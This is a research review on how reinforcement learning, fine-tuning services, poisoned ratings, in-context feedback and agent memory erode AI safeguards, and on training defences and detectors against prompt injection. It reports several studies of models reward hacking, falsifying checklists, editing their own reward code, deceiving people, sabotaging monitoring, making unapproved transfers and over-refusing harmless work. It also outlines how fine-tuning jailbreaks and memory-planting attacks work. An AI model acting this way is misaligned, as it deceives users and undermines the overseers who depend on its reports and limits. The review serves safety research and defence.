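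The larger weakness is that all the users were simulated. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to show much. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to resemble the simulated ones, which seems plausible. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which real people gave the feedback and models learned to convince them that wrong answers were right. Paid raters may be a safer source of feedback than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

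### Why the obvious fixes fell short

To maintain the model's safety training, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data, but this helped little.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried turning the removed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining two good ones did not reliably do better than either alone.

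The filter failed in different ways in different environments. In booking-assistance, it stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, the model suggested to a user who had asked about a film festival that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring. Users would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never notice this kind of steering, and the filter often missed it too. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter recognised and removed most harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained. Presumably, the slightly more harmful replies among these still scored higher than the slightly less harmful ones, and the model extrapolated.

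Standard safety benchmarks mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the original model scored 0.14, where higher is worse. The therapy model scored 0.21 when every user was gameable and 0.13 when 2% were. The version trained with extra safety data scored best, at 0.06, but still encouraged users' harmful habits. These benchmarks use general questions, which lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer can test the model on conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester usually doesn't have them.

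### Reward hacking in commercial training

Results from an 8-billion-parameter model talking to invented users are weak evidence about commercial training in 2026, but companies have since described similar effects in their own systems. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then included replies from the resulting model in the training of newer models, which also picked up the habit.

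Most of the evidence comes from coding, where a program scores the model's work by running tests. Developers often build the training tasks from real bugs in public software, so a correct fix already exists. An agent that finds and copies it gets the same reward as one that works it out.

The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba removed the known sources of leaked fixes before training, according to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), but in the later stages of training the agents found new ways to retrieve fixes over the internet. The team could not cut off internet access because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it wrote a rule that blocked suspicious network requests and told the agent why. The team then inspected the agents' work manually and found that the hacking had effectively disappeared.

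Rogero reads this as evidence that training reinforces hacks, and it is probably the clearest published case. The Qwen team points out that the model was also becoming more capable, so some of the new hacks may have appeared because it was now able to carry them out.

Two other developers found the same kind of leak. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracked attempts to look up the answers while a model trained in flawed environments. Xiaomi then corrected the environments and found no hacking in its own model. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that recovered solutions from leftover copies of the software, both in training and on benchmarks. Its developers deleted the copies, and they protected the test files so that an agent could not improve its score by changing the tests.

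These repairs remove an opportunity but leave the model's incentive unchanged. They work for leaks that someone has noticed. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team reports that targeted checks suppress hacking, but argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, because optimisation widens the gap between what developers measure and what they want. The evidence on whether better models hack more is mixed. Rogero cites three comparisons. Two found that better models generally do hack more, each with one company's models as an exception, and the third found the opposite.

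Asking a model not to cheat does little to stop it. Rogero reproduces June 2025 results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which a model hacked a task in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. The rate was 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer intended.

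### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A model that copies a bug fix has not lost its safeguards against serious harm, but a study Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that learning to cheat can damage them. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded them for this. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, the kind agents do.

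Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the main effect on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. As in Anthropic's study, the prompt contained hints about how to exploit the tests. After training, they put the models in unrelated situations. In one, an AI trading assistant could fabricate evidence that a human colleague had broken the rules, and would gain influence if the colleague were caught. Misalignment rose as the models learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where they never learned to do so.

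Because the models were given hints and broken tests, neither result measures how often ordinary training would produce this, though both show what can follow if it does.

A possible explanation is that training teaches a model to aim for the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

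The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded something other than what OpenAI's leadership wanted. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leadership that wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task that it could not finish without that tool.

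| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's behaviour depended far more on what it thought would score well. The 87% is close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from the belief that honesty would be rewarded. The model was honest mainly when it believed this. A second test, about falsifying official reports, gave a similar result.

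Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with preferences that have no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Results changed comparatively little across those stages when the documents set those other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the model was simply getting better at learning from the documents.

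They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. On one coding-style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Reward hacking therefore seems to increase reward-seeking, but much more in some models than in others.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, at stages before any safety training, so it does not describe the o3 that customers used. It matters for safeguards because safety training is also scored by a grader. If a model already follows the grader, training it to be honest might mostly teach it which situations get checked. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow, but the direct evidence for it is still preliminary. Monitoring the model's written reasoning to fix the problem is also risky, because penalising the model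 for flagged reasoning can teach it to conceal that reasoning.

### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's study also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. One of the prompts Jose and Stastny used included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

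The usual explanation is that the instruction changes what the model learns from cheating. Without the instruction, the model is rewarded for doing something it has learned to regard as wrong, which may strengthen a general tendency to do wrong. With it, the model is doing as it was told when it cheats. Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand why the instruction works.

In Anthropic's study, inoculation was the most reliable of the mitigations tested. Jose and Stastny found that it also worked on Llama, where inoculated models had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. Inoculation kept the hacking from leading to broader misalignment, but the models still hacked, so that problem needs a separate fix.

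It also has some reported gaps:

- Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues in 2026, found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. Jose and Stastny used some of the same evaluations and got a clear one, so the difference may lie in the models or the training environments.
- The wording matters. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which inoculating a model against a complex trait required a specific prompt.
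- The misalignment may survive out of sight. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide it behind contextual triggers, so that it appears only when the context contains certain cues. A model could then pass a general safety test, much as the therapy models did.
- Telling a model that cheating is fine can make it learn to cheat sooner.

Inoculation also requires control over the training prompts. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could protect a model in advance against later training by someone else. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model seemed to adopt this view, speaking well of reward hacking and maintaining its position in debate. But when they ran the same reinforcement learning as before, it learned to hack faster than the unprotected model and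 became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

This raises a question about the o3 experiment, which used the same technique to change the model's beliefs. The objection is weaker there because Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour immediately after training on the documents, with no further training. But they acknowledge that the documents could have changed the model in unintended ways.

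### Outsiders who retrain the model

The examples so far involve developers weakening their own models' safeguards, but outsiders with access to training can do it deliberately. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it without asking, and several companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. The customer uploads examples and gets a private version of the model without seeing the weights.

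*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a malicious customer who controls the training examples and settings such as the learning rate. The penalty for drifting from the starting model offers no protection against this customer, because the customer wants the model to drift.

A very small amount of training data can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune, using only a paying customer's access and with the companies' moderation systems running. It reports that the attack removed the models' safeguards entirely, and that as few as 10 harmful examples could eliminate almost all refusals. The models that companies offer for fine-tuning are not necessarily their most capable, which limits the harm somewhat.

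Providers can screen the uploaded examples, add their own safety examples, test the finished model before releasing it to the customer, and monitor what it writes in use. None of these measures is reliable by itself, and there is some evidence on how well they work together.

Screening has the most visible effect. According to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025), OpenAI rejected a whole training job if it flagged a single example as harmful, and its filters blocked the researchers' early attempts. This makes an attack slower and more expensive, but a persistent attacker may still get through. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on GPT-4 in which attackers defeated four defenses in the same system: data screening, added safety examples, testing after training and output filters.

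*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs* distinguishes between monitoring the finished model with an unmodified model and with the fine-tuned model itself. An unmodified model still has its safeguards, but may not recognise disguised harmful content. The fine-tuned model might recognise such content, but the attacker trained that model. Stricter checks of any kind also reject more honest customers, many of whom work with medical, legal or security material that can trigger a filter.

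Fine-tuning services can also help attackers who never use the retrained model. These services report the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the customer's examples. The survey describes attackers who used the loss to score candidate prompt injections against closed models, which otherwise give them much cruder feedback.

### Poisoned ratings

Training on user ratings can change the model that everyone uses, and submitting a rating takes no special access. A malicious customer who fine-tunes a model, by contrast, damages only a private copy.

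*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with an ordinary account who can write prompts and vote replies up or down. Because a model's replies vary at random, the attacker can vote for the ones that serve the attack. When the developer later trains on those votes, the change affects all users and persists. In the experiments, a single user could insert false facts, make the model more likely to write insecure code, and plant fake financial news. A lasting preference for insecure code is a serious problem in a coding agent, but the results do not show that votes can remove a model's refusals.

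A filter that looks for rule-breaking would have trouble detecting this attack, because each vote is a legitimate use of the product. The experiments in which 2% of users were gameable suggest that averaging over many users may not help much either, if the harmful ratings all concern the same narrow topic. When nobody else asks about that topic, there are no other ratings to offset the attacker's.

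Older work on poisoned preference data suggests some partial defences. The attackers in these studies had more access than the one Hillel and colleagues considered, because they could insert whole comparisons between replies into the training set. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that the choice of training algorithm affected how much such data degraded a model's alignment, and that a method called IPO was the most resistant. In standard RLHF, developers may use the same data to train both the language model and the reward model that scores its replies, so a poisoned comparison can corrupt both. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that using separate data for the two made the attack less effective.

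## How feedback during a task changes an agent's behaviour

An agent can adapt to feedback without further training, because each result, error message and score is added to its context. A model that would almost never try an approach at the start of a task may well try it after three others have failed.

Users usually want an agent to adapt to feedback during a task. This lets a coding agent run a program, read the error and fix the bug. When adapting goes wrong, it is because the feedback, as in training, measures only part of what people care about.

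### In-context reward hacking

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) named this problem "in-context reward hacking" in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. The term covers cases where a deployed model optimises an objective, possibly an unwritten one, and causes harmful side effects in doing so. They describe two ways this can happen.

In output-refinement, the agent keeps improving a piece of work. One example is an agent that posts on Twitter to increase engagement. It retrieves its earlier tweets into its context and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases engagement but also toxicity.

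In policy-refinement, the agent changes its plan. Suppose the bank rejects the electricity payment because the account doesn't have enough money. The agent could stop and tell the user, or it could move money out of the user's savings and try again. The second plan pays the bill but includes a transfer nobody approved. A test in which every payment goes through would not reveal this behaviour.

In experiments by Pan and colleagues, both effects grew with more rounds of feedback, and neither better prompts nor larger models removed the problem. They say prompts failed because people forget to state some constraints and models don't always follow the stated ones. The finding about size is less secure today because it can only cover models that existed by mid-2024. Their advice to testers, which has aged better, is to run more rounds of feedback, simulate several feedback loops, and insert unusual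 events, such as a rejected payment.

### What repeated reflection can uncover

In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues measured how much feedback within a task can change a model's behaviour. In their main test, a user asks an agent to confirm that a checklist was complete before an expensive experiment began. The agent finds that some of its own items are unfinished, and the experiment is already running. An honest report scores −1, and making the list look complete scores 1. After a low score, the software shows the agent its score and asks it to reflect on how to do better. The agent then tries again with all its earlier attempts and reflections in context.

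OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the runs with reflection. The single-attempt result puts the chance per attempt below about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist at most about 0.3% of the time. The feedback therefore accounts for most of the 2%. For the other three models, gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero in single attempts to as much as 97% with reflection. The more capable models generally falsified the checklist more often and in fewer rounds.

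The set-up strongly encouraged dishonesty, because only a false report could earn a high score and the software in effect marked each truthful report as a failure. The experiment shows that a model which looks honest in single attempts can become dishonest under repeated feedback, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary tasks. The most serious task tested whether a model would alter the code that calculates its own reward, and reflection alone never led a model to do so.

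Reflection can also affect training, because it brings out behaviour that would otherwise be too rare for training to reinforce. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained gpt-4o-mini on its own high-scoring attempts at a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. When those attempts came from runs with reflection, the trained model altered its own reward code in two of three repetitions, though very rarely. It never did so when they came from single-attempt runs, but the comparison is fairly weak because two of the three single-attempt repetitions produced too few successes to complete the training.

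### Cheating on hard tasks in 2025 and 2026

Newer models cheat in less contrived settings, including when they are told not to. In METR's June 2025 test, simple requests not to cheat made little difference. In another version of the prompt, METR told the model that researchers would use its work to fight Alzheimer's disease and asked it to take no shortcuts. The model still hacked the task in 70% of runs, compared with 80% under the original prompt, according to the table that Rogero reproduces. All the rates in the table are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. If there were 20, the difference is two runs, and it would be unwise to conclude that any of the wordings helped.

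In two smaller sets of experiments, both posted on the forum LessWrong, instructions were also a weak safeguard. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* gave four models a sorting task under varying pressure. When the task was impossible, they often hacked the tests even though the prompt prohibited it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

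METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use methods that the task forbids. The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR normally estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with cheating attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

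The cheating rate also needs careful interpretation, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect it. OpenAI had to approve the published account under a confidentiality agreement, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. If a later model had a lower measured rate, it might be cheating less, or it might have learned to evade detection.

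METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a broader review that included the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence included incidents that the companies had published or privately disclosed, so it is a better guide to what agents sometimes do than to how often they do it.

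None of these tests separates what an agent learned during the task from tendencies it acquired in training. Probably both matter, with training making a model willing to cheat and a failed attempt prompting it to do so. This account fits the results of a benchmark by Thaman, cited by Rogero, in which some models hacked harder versions of the tasks but not the standard ones.

Agents also sometimes look for another route when something blocks the first one. The Qwen team's coding agents found new ways to retrieve bug fixes after the team had removed the known sources, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents even attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Many such attempts fail. Rogero describes an Anthropic analysis of a web-browsing test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried 18 times to recover the answer key and succeeded twice. A collection of incidents also leaves out the runs in which a blocked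 agent stopped and reported the problem.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often. McKee-Reid and colleagues' results suggest that they do, but those results cover four models from one company. The later comparisons in Rogero's review disagree, and task difficulty may partly explain why. A stronger model can solve more of the easy tasks without cheating, but it can also find more ways to cheat on hard ones.

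### How memory carries a change into later tasks

Without a memory, all of this ends with the task. With one, an agent can carry what it learned into later tasks, and developers increasingly build agents to do so. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the usual design. After each task, the software condenses the agent's actions and the feedback into a short note in a memory M. For a new task x, it retrieves only the relevant notes, M(x), and the output is then

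y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the same model as before. Only its input has changed.

Zhao and colleagues let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks, either browsing websites or doing simulated household chores, and then gave the agents harmful requests. With a fixed memory, the share of these requests that the agents carried out (the attack success rate) rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

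In a second experiment, the memory kept growing while the agent worked. Because long contexts can themselves make models less reliable, the researchers also removed the notes and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Web, before | Web, with memory | Web, longer instructions | Household, before | Household, with memory | Household, longer instructions |
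|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Longer instructions had little effect on safety, so the content of the notes must have made the agents less safe. The notes explain how to get things done and contain almost nothing about when to stop. A note on lighting a stove is harmless until someone asks a household robot to start a fire. Agents that retrieved more notes at a time were less safe, and their safety did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps.

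Part of the increase, however, reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, the main cause in 18 to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, was that the agent had learned from the notes to format its output correctly. Those agents had probably been failing at the harmful task before, which is easy to mistake for caution in benchmark results. In the web tests, the share was 0 to 17%.

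*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of real software bugs three times and drew strategies from its attempts. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code, and the attack success rate was 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent presumably tried to comply but did not produce the harmful program.

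### When the memory contains ratings

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from customers' approval. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. This resembles the models that learned to please simulated users in training, but here the lesson is stored in a file of notes.

To test how easily models follow bad precedents, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up history of actions and ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that followed the history against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model acted against those interests in any case. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, and real memories may contain fewer bad precedents.

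They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see whether such a precedent could arise by itself. The agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it suggests that a developer who tests an agent only at launch, or even once a month, could miss a sudden change.

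Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision helped somewhat. In the rating cases, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues also added notes about harmful requests that the agent had refused. These largely prevented the rise in attack success, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks, apparently because it had learned to refuse too much.

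Drift is harder to measure while an agent is working, because its tasks change along with its memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with seven memory designs on long streams of harmless tasks. Unsafe behaviour increased in agents with memory but also in agents without it, so some of the rise came from the order of the tasks. A fair test has to compare agents with and without memory at the same point in the stream, or use identical questions before and after, as Zhao and colleagues did.

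Some agents save programs as well as notes. Shao and colleagues tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a small program for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Averaged across eight models, 65.5% of the results were unsafe, either because the program had a flaw or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. Another system used scores on coding problems to redesign the steps around a model. The resulting procedure, writing three answers and combining them, looked reasonable, but the refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This was partly because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one.

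### Memories that an attacker plants

An attacker could also use a malicious email to plant an instruction that persists in an agent's memory. In later sessions, the instruction may look like the agent's own experience, so the attack can succeed after the agent has finished reading the email. A dishonest customer could exploit ratings by praising an agent for each undeserved refund.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that mixes misleading memories with ordinary ones over several rounds. It covers deliberately planted memories, unreliable tool results and biased feedback. The models became substantially less safe as biased memories accumulated, and fixed instructions in the prompt did not protect them adequately.

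Problems in an agent's memory are easier for developers to fix than problems in its training, because a memory is usually plain text that they can read, delete or restore to an earlier version. That should help against a planted note that someone can recognise as malicious, but much less against the kind of drift that Zhao and colleagues measured, where every note was harmless when read by itself.

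## Training models to ignore injected instructions, and filtering what they read

A planted instruction can do harm as soon as an agent reads it, and again later if the agent saves it to memory. Developers therefore try to stop such instructions early, either by training the model to ignore them or by running a detector that blocks or removes them before they reach the model.

### The instruction hierarchy

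A ranking of message roles, like the one in the gpt-oss format, works only if the model has learned to follow it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught such a ranking to an earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The model was meant to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fit with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to ignore it. For example, a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not sell them a car for a dollar.

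The researchers built different training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they had a model split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, and placed the parts at different ranks. The target was the reply to the whole request. For conflicting ones, the target was the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction, or a refusal if ignoring that instruction left nothing sensible to do.

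For web pages, the researchers used a cruder rule, treating every instruction as conflicting. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections, rewarding it when one confused the target model. They then put these injections into search results and trained the target model to give its original answer.

Training on these examples raised robustness by up to 63% compared with a similar model trained without them. Robustness rose by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. However, the trained model wrongly refused more often on two sets of harmless prompts, one of which imitated jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed. Their rule for web pages also doesn't suit an assistant that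 pays bills, since a bill is an instruction to pay.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and weights violations at the top more heavily in training. However, trusting labels creates a new risk. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), text gains influence once it carries a privileged label, so an attacker benefits from forging one. Labels had little influence in the four open models that Ye and colleagues tested, so the size of this risk probably varies between models.

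### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two ranks, the developer's prompt and the data. An application passes them separately to ordinary software, which joins them with reserved tokens that mark where the data begins. The software also deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for one of those tokens, so an attacker cannot insert a copy of the boundary.

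The model then has to learn what the boundary means. The researchers started from a model with no instruction training and fine-tuned it on a mix of normal and attacked examples. In the attacked examples, the data contained an extra instruction, and the target reply ignored it.

In tests on Llama and Mistral models trained with StruQ, every hand-written attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. Optimised attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ cut the success rate from 97% to 9% for an attack in which another language model writes the injections, but only from 97% to 58% for GCG, the gradient attack.

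Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suggested that the training objective might explain this weakness. StruQ minimises

−log π(y₊ | x)

where x is an attacked input, y₊ is the reply to the real instruction and π is the model in training. This makes the good reply more likely. In a classifier with two labels, it would also make the bad one less likely by the same amount. But a language model has an enormous number of possible replies, so the extra probability may come from other replies and leave y₋, the reply to the injected instruction, nearly as likely as before.

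SecAlign therefore trains on both replies, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each input with its preferred and rejected reply, DPO minimises

−log σ( β · log[π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x)] − β · log[π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here π₀ is the starting model, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β again controls how far the model moves from π₀. The loss falls when π raises the probability of the good reply, relative to π₀, more than that of the bad one. Software can build the training data without human raters, because it is always clear which reply answers the injected instruction.

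Across five models, hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. Optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and at most a quarter as often as they did against StruQ. This was even though the attackers had the model's weights and SecAlign's training had used only two simple kinds of attack. An attack counted as successful if the model answered the injected instruction, and the tests did not involve an agent with tools.

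Later attacks were more effective, although these defences had seemed to generalise well. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks that break fine-tuned defences by exploiting the model's architecture, and Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MetaSecAlign, SecAlign's successor, in 96% of cases. Resistance to GCG, which searches token by token, was a poor predictor of resistance to attacks that a language model writes in ordinary English.

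### Generating new attacks during training

StruQ and SecAlign train models on attacks written in advance. In adversarial training, a program generates new attacks while the model trains, and the model learns from those that work.

Google used this approach for Gemini 2.5, as described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It used an automated attacker to produce strong injections and inserted them into conversations involving tools. It fine-tuned the model on safe replies that stayed close to the model's usual style, to avoid making it worse at other things, and also used reinforcement learning. But in Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search attack succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no other defence. They did not test a copy without adversarial training, so their results do not show how much the training helped.

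OpenAI reported larger gains in 2026. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, with new attacks generated during training. They wanted to avoid two problems. A model can break the instruction hierarchy simply because it is bad at following instructions, and it can learn to score well by refusing too much. A program can check the answers to the tasks, as *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes, so the reward does not depend on another model's grading.

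Training raised average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1% and cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability. The trained model also reached the top score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, which uses a fixed set of attacks. The 16 benchmarks included attacks by human testers, which are better evidence, but the 94.1% average combines them with easier tests.

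Generated attacks are not necessarily varied. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on injections from an attacker that was rewarded for each success. The attacker found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. After the model was trained, the success rate of one family of attacks not included in its training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

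Their own method, RETA, gives the attacker a second reward for originality. A language model summarises the strategy behind each new injection, and another scores from 1 to 5 how well a dictionary of known strategies explains it. The reward is

1 − (score − 1)/4

so a familiar strategy earns nothing and an entirely new one earns 1. The researchers regularly add successful new strategies to the dictionary, which makes repeating them less rewarding.

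They then train the defending model on the successful attacks. They reward it for completing the user's task, for not completing the attacker's, and for reasoning before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. That request is more stable to check against than the wording of an injection, because an attacker can keep rewording the injection but cannot change the request.

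The model resisted attacks better when it was trained on generated attacks than when it was trained only on fixed ones. Against a search attack on 40 AgentDojo cases, the version trained only on fixed attacks failed in 50% of cases, and the version trained on generated attacks failed in 17.5%. Adding the reasoning and the combined rewards reduced this to 7.5%, or three cases. The evidence that the originality reward itself helps is weaker. After five rounds of training, attacks of a type left out of training succeeded 20% of the time with that reward and 25% without it.

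The full comparison on Qwen3-4B used five types of fixed attack and six adaptive ones:

| Defence | Fixed attacks, success | Adaptive attacks, success | User's task completed under adaptive attack | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 65.0% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 56.7% | 63.9% |
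| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

RETA was the only defence in the table that did well against both kinds of attack, but it completed fewer of the user's tasks than MetaSecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attacks succeeded 3.75% of the time against RETA and 5.00% against MetaSecAlign. With six attacks on each of 40 cases, those rates amount to 9 and 12 successes out of 240, which is hardly a difference.

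These low rates may not carry over to stronger models. The search attack, run with Nasr and colleagues' settings, succeeded against the undefended Qwen model in only 57.5% of cases, a much lower rate than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attacks may fail on a small model because it cannot complete the attacker's task. RETA's attacker also practised on an undefended model, so the defending model never trained on attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

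In some of the failures that He and colleagues read, the model identified an instruction as untrusted in its reasoning but carried it out anyway. In others, it rejected information it needed for the user's task because the information came from a tool. An assistant with this fault might decline to use the account number on a genuine bill.

### What detectors read and where they draw the line

Most detectors analyze the text entering or leaving the model. Some analyze the model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights, and others change the input slightly and check whether the answer changes.

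A typical detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary text. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors with the threshold set to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts. An inbox assistant with the same error rate would wrongly flag about one in 20 genuine emails.

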